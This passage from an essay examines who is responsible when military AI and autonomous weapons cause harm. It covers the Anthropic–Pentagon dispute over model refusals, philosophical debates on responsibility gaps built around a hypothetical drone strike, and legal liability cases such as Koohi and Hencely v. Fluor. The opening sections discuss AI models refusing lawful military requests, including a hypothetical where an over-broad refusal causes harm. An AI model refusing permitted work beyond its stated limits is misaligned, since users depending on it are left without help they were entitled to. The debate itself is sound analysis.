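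The power such a refusal gives a company depends on whether other companies can supply a useful model. If only one could, its refusal would come close to a veto over national policy. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking such a veto, but he had also told the company that the Pentagon had many other vendors. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move the Pentagon's work to one of them.

So the principles conflict less than the two sides' rhetoric suggests. The Pentagon may reject a model with limits it dislikes, and Anthropic may decline to sell one without them. Neither principle justifies punishing a company in its unrelated business or hiding refusals from a customer whose soldiers depend on the model.

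### What OpenAI accepted, and what Anthropic publishes

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI said the contract allowed its models to be used for all lawful purposes but left the company in control of its safety software. Under the contract, OpenAI's models would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy required human control.

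That last condition adds little to existing rules, and it would weaken if the Pentagon relaxed its policy. The safety software could matter more if it can block requests. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater", though he was a competitor who had just lost the Pentagon's business. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could also apply to OpenAI, since a company that deliberately makes its software block requests is controlling how that software functions.

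Anthropic publishes a constitution describing the values and behaviour it wants from Claude. The document covers the company's general-access models, and Anthropic says in it that some models trained for specialised uses do not fully fit it. An outsider therefore cannot use it to predict what Claude Gov would refuse. Secrecy may be reasonable for some military details, but the officers who rely on the model need to know what it would refuse.

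### Who answers for a refusal, or for its removal

In a hypothetical case, a company's tests show that its model sometimes mistakes ambulances for troop carriers in dusty conditions, so the company trains the model to refuse to identify vehicles when visibility is poor. If the model then refuses in clear weather and a unit fails to see an attack coming, the company bears part of the responsibility, because it chose to add the refusal and could have tested whether the model refused only in poor visibility.

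Control over refusals also makes a company more responsible for what it lets through. If the company knew about the ambulances and did nothing, it could not excuse itself by saying the army chose the target. But a company is responsible only for what it could foresee or influence. If an army secretly broke Anthropic's contract and put Claude in an armed drone, the army would deserve most of the blame, because Anthropic could not see or stop that use.

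Suppose the army removes the refusal, and the model directs a strike on an ambulance in a dust storm. The officials who removed the refusal had a warning about this error, so they cannot call the death unforeseeable. They might have had a good reason for removing it, such as an independent check on every vehicle, but they would have to show that the check was adequate.

The company would not escape blame just because the army had accepted more of it. If the company removed the refusal at the army's request while still believing the model was unsafe, it knowingly helped create the danger. Both can be fully to blame for the same death, just as two people who push a car off a cliff with someone inside are each fully to blame. Whether a court could make the company pay is a separate question.

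A maker that decides what its model will refuse therefore owes its military customer a list of those refusals, test results that include lawful requests the model wrongly refuses, and notice before a new version changes either. A state that wants a refusal removed should record who asked for the change, what the maker warned about, and what protection replaced it. Amodei's emails to Michael already provide part of such a record in the Anthropic dispute. If the Pentagon later used Claude in an autonomous weapon, and the weapon killed civilians through a failure the emails describe, investigators could start with the official who read the warning and approved the use anyway.

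## The argument that nobody is responsible, and the replies

People usually blame someone for a death only if that person had some control over what happened and knew, or should have known, that it might happen. A driver whose brakes fail without warning does not control the car, and a nurse who injects a drug from a wrongly labelled bottle does not know what is in it. Most people would look for someone else to blame, such as the mechanic or the pharmacist. Some philosophers argue that when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, there may be nobody to blame.

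Suppose Major Lund sends a drone into a valley to destroy enemy rocket launchers and their crews. The drone's software learned to recognise launchers from examples, and it adjusts itself after every mission. The drone attacks a lorry carrying irrigation pipes, killing a farmer and his two daughters. In trials, about one attack in 200 had hit a civilian vehicle, compared with one in 100 for aircraft with human crews. Lund knew these figures and followed every rule for using the drone. But nobody had tested the drone on lorries carrying pipes, and the engineers cannot explain why it attacked this one after flying past several others.

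Lund could have kept the drone on the ground, but she could not call it back once it was out of radio range. She knew it might hit a civilian vehicle, but not that it would hit this one. So she had some control and some knowledge, but philosophers disagree about whether she had enough of either to deserve blame.

### Matthias on learning machines and Sparrow on war

The operator of an ordinary machine is responsible for harm it does when it works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is usually responsible when it does not. Matthias argues that learning machines do not fit this arrangement, because neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what they will do. He thinks society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

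This is different from failing to find a culprit. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, gives the example of someone who steps in chewing gum on the street. Whoever dropped it is to blame but is long gone. In the cases that worry Matthias, a perfect investigation would still find nobody to blame.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the idea to war. His main example is an aircraft controlled by AI that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whom a court should try. Robillard (2025), in *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, a critic of the argument, sets it out roughly as follows:

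1. An army may wage war only if we can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. We cannot justly hold the programmers of an autonomous weapon responsible for the deaths it causes.
3. We cannot justly hold the commander responsible for them.
4. We cannot hold the weapon itself responsible for them.
5. Nobody else is a plausible candidate.
6. So no army may wage war with autonomous weapons.

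Sparrow supports the second premise by comparing programmers to parents, whom we do not blame for what their adult children do. A weapon that chooses for itself will sometimes act in ways its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. On the third premise, he argues that the more freely a weapon picks its targets, the less the commander's orders determine whom it kills. The fourth depends on his view that we can hold something responsible only if we can punish it, and that we cannot punish a machine because it cannot suffer.

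Sparrow's first premise is that an army owes its enemies the respect of having someone take responsibility for killing them. If nobody does, we "treat our enemy like vermin", in a phrase that Robillard quotes.

Sparrow also compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A ten-year-old with a rifle makes choices that his officer cannot fully control, but he is too young to bear full blame for them. Sparrow thinks this gap in responsibility is one of the many reasons it is wrong to send children to war. He puts autonomous weapons in the same position, because they are too independent for their commanders to answer for and not developed enough to answer for themselves.

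### Knowingly taking a risk

The comparison with child soldiers can also support the opposite conclusion. In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, an officer gives a child a weapon and the child kills civilians. Most people would blame the officer rather than the child, because the officer created a danger he knew he could not control. If they are right, Lund cannot excuse herself just by saying the drone was out of radio range.

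The chapter's other example is a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure and injures a cyclist. She cannot control the car during the seizure, but she is responsible for the injury because she knew she might have a seizure and chose to drive anyway. People can therefore be responsible for an event they cannot control once it has begun, as long as they freely chose to start it and knew what could follow. Miller argues similarly that politicians and commanders who deploy a weapon they know, or should know, to be unpredictable are morally responsible for the unjust harm it does.

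They also need to know less than Matthias assumes. Lund could not predict which vehicle the drone would hit, but killing civilians is a familiar kind of mistake, and she knew roughly how often it happened. The chapter accepts that a gap could remain if nobody could have foreseen even the kind of harm.

These examples defeat Sparrow's third premise as a general claim, because some commanders plainly are responsible. They do not show that Lund deserves blame. Every driver knows that driving can kill, yet few people blame a careful driver who hits a child running out from behind a bus. Suppose the driver with epilepsy had taken her medicine, gone five years without a seizure, and had her doctor's permission to drive. She would still owe the cyclist an explanation, but many people would not blame her. Blame for taking a risk depends on whether the risk was reasonable.

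Lund's risk was arguably reasonable, because sending a human crew would have doubled the chance of hitting a civilian vehicle. Launching the drone on market day, when farm lorries filled the road, would not have been reasonable. Even if the risk she took was reasonable, Lund still has to answer for the three deaths, like Colonel Castell in the warehouse example.

Officials above Lund are in a different position. An error rate of one in 200 is a small risk for a single attack, but an official who approves 10,000 attacks can expect about 50 to hit civilian vehicles. He does not know which ones, but he can be almost certain there will be some. If another month of work would have halved the error rate and he had no good reason for refusing to wait, he is to blame for about 25 of those strikes, even though nobody could identify them.

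Oimann's survey of the debate about lethal autonomous weapons systems, *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (2023), is more cautious about blaming commanders. Several philosophers, including Johannes Himmelreich and Sven Nyholm, look for an answer in the military hierarchy, where superiors are responsible for what their subordinates do. Oimann points out that commanders train their own soldiers, while other people largely determine how a weapon behaves. It would also be hard to establish how much Lund should have known about the drone. Blaming her only because of her rank would be unfair, and an example of the misplaced blame that Elish describes.

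### The programmers and the weapon

The case for excusing the programmers is weaker than Sparrow suggests. In *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Galliott and Forge (2021) disagree about whether anyone should design such weapons, but agree that designers can be responsible for what the weapons do. Galliott argues that designers cannot deny responsibility for a weapon that behaves erratically, because they know its programming may be imperfect.

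Forge holds that designers are always responsible for providing a means to kill, but responsible for particular deaths only if they had reason to believe that someone would use the weapon in the conflict where those deaths occurred. He does not blame Paul Mauser, who designed a carbine in 1898, for the massacres that German death squads committed with it in the Soviet Union more than 40 years later.

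The engineers behind Lund's drone could not use Mauser's excuse if they were still updating its software during the war. Sparrow's comparison with parents fails for the same reason, since parents cannot regularly correct a grown son's instincts the way engineers can update a drone's software.

Even so, a fault in the design does not settle who is responsible for the deaths. Oimann complains that some critics of the gap think they have answered the argument by pointing to designers' duties, although the argument concerns responsibility for using the weapon. We cannot work out who is responsible for a particular shot from the manufacturer's duty to make a safe rifle. But Oimann accepts that the distinction between designers and users is becoming less clear, because engineers now make some targeting decisions that soldiers used to make. An engineer who set the drone's firing threshold helped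 determine which vehicles it would attack.

Robillard thinks the argument rests on a confusion about what the weapon is. If it really makes decisions, it is responsible for them, and it also has rights or at least interests that matter morally. If it does not, responsibility falls on the people who designed, deployed and used it. Someone is responsible in both cases, so there is no gap in responsibility. He thinks no computer program will ever be conscious, so he holds the people responsible.

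Both halves of this dilemma are open to doubt. A child soldier makes decisions without being fully responsible for them, so an autonomous weapon might too. And a person is not always to blame when something that isn't an agent causes harm. When a tree falls on a passer-by, for example, sometimes nobody is to blame. Robillard accepts that there are genuine accidents, though he says they are not unique to autonomous weapons. His argument therefore leaves open whether anyone deserves blame for Lund's strike. He is more persuasive when he warns that talk of a gap may encourage designers and commanders to think they are not responsible.

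A few philosophers would hold the weapon responsible. Oimann quotes Daniel Tigard's suggestion that people could impose sanctions on a machine by restricting what it may do or rewriting its code. The army should certainly restrict or reprogram Lund's drone, but doing so would repair the drone more than punish it.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that blaming something is pointless if others' reactions cannot affect it physically or mentally, as is the case with today's machines. The chapter does not rule out that future machines will be different. It describes a thought experiment in which a scientist replaces a person's cells one by one with chips that do the same job, which makes it harder to dismiss the idea that a machine could feel pain. But feeling pain would not be enough to make a machine morally responsible, since dogs feel pain and nobody holds a dog morally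 responsible for knocking over a vase with its tail.

### Whether every death needs a culprit

Sparrow's first premise could mean that an army must be able to blame someone every time it kills the wrong person. Read that way, it would forbid almost every weapon, because a shell with a hidden flaw can fall short and hit a farmhouse even though the manufacturer, inspectors and gun crew all did their jobs. Simpson and Müller point out that war already contains accidents for which nobody is to blame.

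Oimann describes two similar arguments. Patrick Taylor Smith says human soldiers also act in ways their commanders neither ordered nor could have foreseen. This is a better defense of commanders than of autonomous weapons, because a court can try a soldier but not a weapon. Sebastian Köhler compares AI systems to police dogs. If a handler takes every reasonable precaution and the dog still bites a bystander, perhaps nobody is responsible.

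The premise is more plausible if it means that an army must ensure someone answers for how it uses a weapon and for any avoidable mistakes. Under that version, it is wrong for armies to use autonomous weapons carelessly, but using them is not wrong in itself.

A defender of Sparrow could object that Lund's drone is not like a faulty shell. The shell missed its target, while the drone found the lorry, classified it as a launcher and attacked it. But a careful gunner who mistook the pipes for launch tubes would also have an excuse. The more important difference is that the gunner could tell an inquiry what he saw and why he fired, whereas the drone's engineers cannot explain its choice. The farmer's family may therefore never learn why he died.

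*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* questions whether a responsibility gap would matter much even if it existed. One purpose of holding people responsible is to prevent the same harm from happening again, and engineers can sometimes do that by correcting the software. Another is to affirm the victim's worth, and the chapter suggests that a funeral can do this too.

The point about prevention is reasonable, though people who expect no blame may be slower to look for faults. The point about funerals is less convincing. A funeral honours the dead however they died, but the farmer's family may want the army to acknowledge that it killed someone it had no right to kill. An official admission and apology would do that better than a funeral, and the army could offer both without blaming any individual.

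### Several people, or an institution

In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge, killing nearly 200 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, nobody checked them, and the ship was unstable to begin with. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* uses the disaster to show that when many people contribute to a death, it can be hard to tell how responsible each one is, but that does not mean nobody is responsible.

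Oimann adds that there is no fixed amount of responsibility to share out. If Lund had ignored a warning about farm traffic and an engineer had hidden a failed test, both could be fully to blame, and there would be more responsibility in total than if a single careless pilot had bombed the lorry. But this reply works only if somebody did something wrong. If Lund and everyone else took proper care, none of them is to blame, however many people were involved.

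Under Miller's theory of joint responsibility, people who act together toward a shared goal are each responsible for the result, jointly with the others, whether or not they are at fault. In his example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb, analysts study drone footage and confirm it, a commander gives the order, and an operator fires. All of them are responsible for killing the man, and Miller thinks they probably deserve praise. Lund and the analysts who chose the valley could likewise be jointly responsible for the attack on the lorry. An engineer who wrote part of the software years earlier for a civilian mapping company is harder to include, because she did not share their goal.

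Attacks by human crews involve many people too. Oimann cites Merel Ekelhof's study of an F-16 pilot attacking a military base with satellite-guided bombs. Other people plan the mission and check the target before take-off. The pilot mainly flies to within range of the target, enters the coordinates and releases the bomb. So it would be misleading to compare Lund's drone with a lone pilot who looks at a lorry and decides for himself whether to attack it.

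An army can also bear responsibility as an institution. Oimann notes that people sometimes hold a group responsible even when it would be unfair to hold any member responsible, but that philosophers dispute whether a group can be a moral agent. An army can investigate, apologise, pay compensation and change its procedures, which may be much of what the farmer's family wants. But it cannot go to prison, and taxpayers would pay any fine.

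Miller suggests that institutions can close some gaps by redesigning people's jobs. For example, an army could require a named officer to test the drone's software after every update, using pictures of civilian vehicles common in the area. If she skipped the test and the drone then hit a lorry full of pipes, she would be to blame for neglecting a check that had previously been nobody's job.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

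Some philosophers propose that people should volunteer to take responsibility. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggest that someone of high standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility for whatever the weapon does. *A Moral Bind?* (Chomanski 2023) examines a similar proposal by Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, the "moral gambit". In this gambit, people who design, develop or deploy an autonomous weapon know that it may do something nobody predicted. They go ahead hoping that it won't, and agree beforehand to accept moral responsibility if it does.

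Taddeo and Blanchard want armies to make this fair by choosing systems that people can interpret, giving decision-makers enough knowledge to judge the risk, and auditing how they use the weapons. They would allow the gambit only for non-lethal weapons, because using a lethal one gambles with other people's lives, so they would not have let Lund launch her drone even if she had accepted responsibility for whatever it did.

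A promise to accept blame does not by itself make someone blameworthy. A man who agrees to take the blame for anything his neighbour does is not guilty of robbery if the neighbour robs a bank. Lund's promise would mean more than his because she also decides whether to launch. It might make her more careful, and it would give the farmer's family someone who had agreed to answer to them. But if the launch was reasonable, her promise would not make it wrong. The promise must also be voluntary, which it hardly is if a captain will lose her promotion for refusing to sign.

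Chomanski's objections are about how armies behave in practice. He doubts they would hold the volunteers to their promise, and cites the 2021 Kabul drone strike, which killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon first said the strike had been necessary to prevent an attack on its troops, then admitted it was a tragic mistake. An inquiry found no violation of law. Two senior commanders recommended that nobody be punished, and the defence secretary agreed.

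Chomanski also cites a 2014 report by Amnesty International on civilian deaths in Afghanistan. Amnesty found that commanders in the American military decided whether a case went to trial, and that they had little reason to pursue cases that might call their own decisions into question. If Lund's commanders had the same power and incentives, her signature might make no practical difference.

If armies did enforce these promises, Chomanski warns, officers might instead refuse to use a weapon that would save lives, because people are more likely to blame them for deaths they cause than for deaths they fail to prevent. He compares them to officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. In the early 1980s, an FDA team was ready to recommend approval of a new kind of insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half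 years. The team leader's supervisor agreed that the drug was safe and effective but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

If Lund had been similarly cautious, she would have sent a human crew and doubled the risk to civilians. An army could reduce both dangers by asking people outside the chain of command to judge her decision on what she knew at the time. They would also need to review decisions not to launch, or officers would learn that refusing was always safe.

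### The wish to punish someone

Even if nobody deserves blame, people may still want to blame someone. John Danaher argued in 2016 that humans are naturally inclined to look for someone to punish when serious harm occurs. As robots do more, he expects more cases where people want to punish someone but there is no suitable candidate, a mismatch he calls a *retribution gap*. Oimann uses the idea to argue that compensation cannot solve the problem. The farmer's widow might receive a large payment and still feel that nobody had answered for her family's deaths. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* suggests that the lack of anyone to punish may be part of why such weapons strike many people as morally odious.

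Experiments suggest that people do blame someone or something. In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024), Markus Kneer and Markus Christen gave people in the United States, Japan and Germany a case based on Sparrow's example of a weapon committing a war crime. Participants were quite willing to hold the weapon itself morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans who used it. Oimann cites a similar result from Furlough and colleagues (2021), who found that people assigned more responsibility to more autonomous robots.

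These results fit Danaher's claim that people want to punish someone, but they complicate his prediction. If people are satisfied with blaming the drone, they may not notice that there is no suitable person to punish. Lund's superiors would then face less pressure to explain themselves, and an army might have a reason to describe its weapons as more autonomous than they are.

Participants in such experiments read short descriptions of events that did not affect them, so a bereaved family might react differently. The experiments also measure whom people blame, which does not establish who deserves it, since people once blamed witches for failed harvests. If nobody is at fault for the farmer's death, punishing Lund to satisfy public anger would add another injustice. Danaher has more recently argued that responsibility gaps are sometimes worth having, and that people should sometimes delegate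 a decision to a machine without trying to close the gap.

### How the positions judge Lund's strike

Oimann sorts the positions by three questions: whether responsibility gaps exist, whether they are a new moral problem, and whether anyone can solve it. She traces much of the disagreement about the first question to what philosophers compare an autonomous weapon to. Those who compare it to a tool tend to deny that there is a gap, while those who compare it to a soldier tend to think there is one. The table shows what the main positions imply about the attack on the lorry.

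| Position | Is there a gap? | Verdict on Lund's strike |
|---|---|---|
| Matthias | Yes | Nobody is responsible |
| Sparrow | Yes | Nobody is responsible, so the army should not have used the drone |
| *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* | Only if nobody could have foreseen such harm | Lund is responsible, because she knew the risk |
| Miller | No | Lund is responsible, jointly with others who knew the risk |
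| Robillard | No | The people behind the drone are responsible, unless it was a genuine accident |
| Simpson and Müller; Köhler | Not one that poses a moral problem | It was an accident, if everyone took proper care |
| Taddeo and Blanchard | Yes, unless someone accepts responsibility in advance | Lund should not have launched a lethal drone |

Much of this disagreement would disappear if the same thing happened again. Suppose an inquiry identifies the problem with the pipes, Lund reads its report, and a week later she sends the unchanged drone back into the valley, where it destroys another farmer's lorry. Oimann calls a case "easy" if someone acted intentionally and "hard" if nobody acted intentionally or carelessly. Unlike the first strike, the second is not a hard case, because Lund carelessly ignored a specific warning.

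An army can therefore turn many hard cases into easier ones by investigating its mistakes quickly and telling the people who launch the weapons what it finds. If the army had never investigated the first strike, Lund might have had the same excuse after the second. The officers who decided not to investigate would be to blame for her ignorance.

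## Legal responsibility of states, commanders, operators and developers

If a court had the power to hear a case about Major Lund's drone attack on the farmer's lorry, it would decide whether a particular defendant broke a particular rule, not who deserves blame in general. The farmer's widow might bring a claim against the state that sent the drone, Lund, Lund's superiors, or the company that made the software. She would have to prove something different against each.

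### The state

Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains most of the modern rules on targeting, requires a state that breaks the rules to pay compensation "if the case demands" and makes it responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do. The United States never ratified the Protocol, but it is bound by the Hague Convention of 1907, which contains almost the same rule. Under the general law of state responsibility, a government is responsible for its soldiers' actions even if they disobeyed orders.

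Article 91 refers to acts by "persons". That covers the soldiers who launch a drone, though not the drone itself, so few lawyers doubt that a state is responsible for what its autonomous weapons do. The widow would not have to name a guilty individual to hold the state liable, so a responsibility gap affects the state's liability less than anyone else's.

Somebody would still have to show that the attack broke a rule, and the law of war does not forbid every mistake. On the usual view, a gunner who takes all feasible precautions and reasonably believes he is firing at rocket launchers does not break the rule of distinction if they turn out to be pipes. Some lawyers think such a mistake should excuse the gunner but not his state. The drone had no beliefs, so a court that accepted the excuse would have to ask whether Lund reasonably believed the drone would attack only launchers and their crews.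 She could point to the test results. The widow could reply that nobody had tested the drone on lorries carrying pipes, but the army would hold most of the evidence.

Finding a court is even harder. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, so the widow would need her government to bring the case. Courts in her own country would normally have to dismiss a claim against a foreign army. In 2012 the International Court ruled that Italy had broken international law by letting its courts hear claims against Germany over Nazi war crimes.

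She could sue in the attacking state's courts. Relatives of Afghans killed in a 2009 airstrike near Kunduz, which a German colonel had ordered, sued in Germany. Germany's highest civil court rejected their claims in 2016, holding that German law on officials' liability did not cover combat abroad. Germany had earlier paid each affected family $5,000 without accepting that it owed them anything.

States sometimes create a special body for claims after a war. In 2023 the Council of Europe set up a register of damage caused by Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The families of the three people killed in Zaporizhzhia could use something like it to record their losses, though a register cannot make Russia pay.

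### The operator

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians, or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Unless a particular crime has its own rule, prosecutors must prove intent and knowledge. A person intends a result if she means to cause it or knows that it will happen "in the ordinary course of events".

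Lund would almost certainly be acquitted, because she meant to destroy launchers and the trials suggested that each attack had a 0.5% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle. The drone cannot be guilty in her place because, as *Warfare* points out, a machine lacks *mens rea*, the guilty state of mind that criminal law requires. *Warfare* suggests that the person who chose to use the weapon may be a better candidate for responsibility, but accepts that it can seem unfair to hold them responsible for an unpredictable act because of that choice.

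The software matters much less if the operator had a criminal purpose. If the crew that sent drones toward the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia knew that it served only civilians, they intentionally attacked a civilian object, even though the software chose which part of the station to hit.

The most disputed cases lie between these two. Suppose an officer sends an untested drone into a crowded city, knowing it may well attack civilians and not caring whether it does. He is reckless, meaning he knowingly takes a serious and unjustified risk. In 2003 judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, trying General Stanislav Galić over attacks on civilians in Sarajevo, held that recklessness was enough for the crime of "wilfully" attacking civilians. The Rome Statute uses the word "intentionally" instead, and ICC judges have generally read its default rule on intent as requiring more than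 recklessness. In 2014 the court's appeals judges, in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, required "virtual certainty" that the result would follow.

Supporters of including recklessness can argue that the strict reading rewards indifference, because the officer avoids guilt by not finding out what his drone will do. The legal scholar Jens David Ohlin argued in *Targeting and the Concept of Intent* (2013) that including it would blur the line between attacking civilians and foreseeing that they may be hurt. A pilot who lawfully bombs an ammunition depot also knows that people next door may die. The worry is serious, but a definition of recklessness limited to unjustified risks would cover the officer with the untested drone without covering the pilot, provided the pilot had respected proportionality and taken precautions.

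The official who approved 10,000 attacks could be virtually certain that some would hit civilian vehicles. That certainty might not satisfy even the strict test, because he could argue that he meant every attack to hit a launcher and that any long air campaign is certain to include mistakes.

The ICC can normally act only if the crime took place in a member state or the suspect is a citizen of one. The United States, Russia and Israel are not members. Ukraine joined in 2025, so the court could in principle try Russians for attacks there, but it would first have to take them into custody. The United States has also imposed sweeping sanctions on the court, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026).

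National military law can also punish negligence. American courts martial can convict a soldier of neglecting a duty, or of manslaughter through serious negligence, without proof that he meant to harm a civilian. They seldom do so after a mistaken strike. The US military disciplined 16 people over the 2015 attack on the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz but charged none of them with a crime. It said the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional.

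### The commander

A commander who orders a crime is guilty of it herself, and under the doctrine of *command responsibility* she can also be liable for crimes she lets her forces commit. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, prosecutors must show that she had effective control of the forces, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to do what she reasonably could to prevent them or have them punished. They must also show that the crimes resulted from her failure to control her forces properly.

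Under this doctrine, a commander who never read the test reports can be liable for what he "should have known", but only if his forces committed a crime. The drone cannot commit a crime, and Lund did not commit one, so her colonel had no crime to prevent or punish, however careless he was about the testing. A gap in the operator's criminal liability therefore leads to a gap in her commander's.

Command responsibility still applies if a person misuses the weapon. If a sergeant sets a drone to fire at anyone on a road used by refugees, and the colonel sees the logs and does nothing, both may be guilty. Even then, convicting the commander can be difficult. In 2018 the ICC's appeals judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose militia had murdered and raped civilians in the Central African Republic, partly because they found that the trial judges had given too little weight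 to the limits on what he could do from another country.

Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR that "the commander remains accountable" for making sure that force is lawful. This correctly describes a commander's duties, but it does not mean that a court can convict the commander of a war crime whenever a weapon goes wrong.

One possible remedy is a separate offence of continuing to use a weapon after learning that it makes unlawful attacks. Lund would be innocent after the first lorry, but guilty if she read the inquiry's report and sent the unchanged drone out again. This would be fairer than treating the weapon as a subordinate and its wrongful attacks as crimes, which would convict commanders of war crimes for what may be carelessness alone.

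### The developer

In many countries, someone hurt by a defective product can sue the maker without proving carelessness, but must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The widow would find both difficult to prove, because the engineers cannot explain why the drone attacked this lorry and the company would say that a weapon with half the error rate of a human crew is not defective. She might answer that a safer version was available, such as one trained on pictures of local farm vehicles.

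The company would have less success arguing that nobody could have predicted what a learning machine would do. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out that civil courts ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not exactly how it happened. They also note that the EU's 2024 directive on product liability requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. On this view, a maker should have planned for the risk of unpredictable behavior, which Matthias thought would excuse everyone.

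Military suppliers have extra protection in the United States. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the family of a Marine helicopter pilot sued the manufacturer. He had survived a crash into the sea but drowned, and the family blamed an escape hatch that opened outward, against the pressure of the water. The US Supreme Court held that a supplier is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if

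1. the government approved reasonably precise specifications,
2. the equipment conformed to them, and
3. the supplier warned the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The reasoning is that the military chose the design, so a jury that held the supplier liable would be overruling the military's judgement. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* explains that *Boyle* built on an exception in the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the government for many injuries but not for its policy choices.

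A hatch is easier to specify precisely than targeting software. An army might require only that the software recognise 90 percent of rocket launchers in daylight. If the company then chooses the training pictures and the firing threshold, it is hard to say that the army approved those choices. The company would be safer from lawsuits if the army examined and approved the training data. The condition about warnings also gives a company a reason to write down its doubts. If Anthropic ever had to rely on *Boyle*, Amodei's emails about how Claude might fail would be useful evidence.

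Another exception in the same statute bars claims arising from the military's "combatant activities" in time of war. The exception protects the government and does not mention contractors, but American courts have extended it to them. The best-known example arose from the destruction of Iran Air flight 655.

### Iran Air flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The crew mistook the plane for an attacking F-14 fighter, sent radio warnings that it did not answer, and shot it down with two missiles. The crew had misread data from Aegis, the ship's combat system, but the case tested nearly every legal route that would be open after a software error.

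No member of the crew stood trial, and the Pentagon punished nobody. The Navy's inquiry concluded that the captain had acted reasonably on what he believed. A war crimes prosecutor today would also have difficulty making a case, because a captain who honestly thinks he is firing at a fighter does not intend to attack civilians. Without a crime by the captain, the prosecutor could not hold his superiors responsible for failing to prevent one.

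Some of the families sued the American government and several companies that had helped build Aegis, claiming that defects in the system had contributed to the mistake. A federal appeals court rejected both claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). It held that the clashes in the Gulf counted as "time of war" even though Congress had not declared war, so the combatant-activities exception protected the government. The court extended this protection to the companies, reasoning that in combat nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people the military directs force against, and that allowing suits against the manufacturers would impose such a duty indirectly.

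This reasoning is persuasive for an enemy pilot, who could hardly complain that a missile was carelessly made, but much less so for airline passengers. The judges recognized the difference but held that the exception also covered people killed by mistake. They also thought it would make little sense to compensate victims of a faulty product when victims of human error in the same battle would get nothing. But one could agree that the two groups should be treated alike and conclude that both deserve compensation.

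Iran took the remaining route and sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989. The United States disputed the court's jurisdiction, and the two governments settled in February 1996, before the court had ruled on that objection. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the 248 Iranians killed, at $300,000 for each wage-earning victim and $150,000 for each of the others. It expressed deep regret but did not admit legal liability.

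The families therefore waited more than seven years and depended on a government that was also bargaining over other claims. Iran could at least argue that the court had jurisdiction, because both countries had ratified civil aviation treaties that provide for sending disputes there. No similar treaty covers a lorry on a farm road, so the widow's government might not be able to bring a case.

### The contractor defence after 2026

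American contractors have less protection now than they did when *Koohi* was decided. In 2016 a suicide bomber at Bagram Air Base in Afghanistan killed five people and badly injured an American soldier, Winston Hencely. The bomber worked for a subcontractor of Fluor, which provided services to the base. Fritze (2026) reports in *Supreme Court allows soldier injured in Bagram suicide bombing to sue contractor* that Hencely accused Fluor of letting the man walk around unsupervised for an hour after his shift and obtain tools he was not authorised to have.

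In *Hencely v. Fluor*, lower courts dismissed a lawsuit against Fluor, a military contractor, because it was working in a war zone under military command. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed them in April 2026 by six votes to three. It held that the combatant-activities exception protects the government's own decisions in combat, and that a contractor can benefit only if the conduct at issue "can fairly be treated as the military's own". Hencely alleged that Fluor had departed from the Army's instructions, so the exception did not stop his lawsuit.

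Justice Samuel Alito objected that a jury would end up judging military decisions in an active war zone. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Refuses to Extend ‘Battlefield Preemption’ Defense* gives an example of this problem from Hencely's suit against Fluor, a military contractor. The Army wanted contractors to hire Afghans, and it had approved the Afghan worker in this case although it knew of his past links to the Taliban. Fluor may therefore still argue that the Army had approved much of what Hencely complains about.

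Under the ruling, a victim's family could probably sue a targeting-software company that promised to test each update on civilian vehicles and skipped the tests, since the omission was the company's own. The case would be different if the army had read the test results and ordered the update anyway, because that decision was the army's. Many cases would be mixed, since officers and engineers adjust systems like Maven together. It is also uncertain how much of *Koohi* survives, because *Hencely* was about supervising an employee, not designing a weapon.

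A second decision makes such cases more expensive to defend. Manfredi (2026) explains in *Supreme Court Holds That Denials Of Contractor “Immunity” Are Not Immediately Appealable* that a contractor who claims to have followed government orders has a defence to liability but no immunity from being sued. If a judge rejects the defence before trial, the contractor must wait until the case ends to appeal. In the meantime, the family's lawyers can demand documents, although the government may be able to keep the most important ones secret.

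A civilian case may help settle how much care AI developers owe to strangers. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that it endangered the public by testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The claim concerns cyberattacks, and OpenAI could not argue in its defense that the military had chosen its safeguards.

### Weapons reviews

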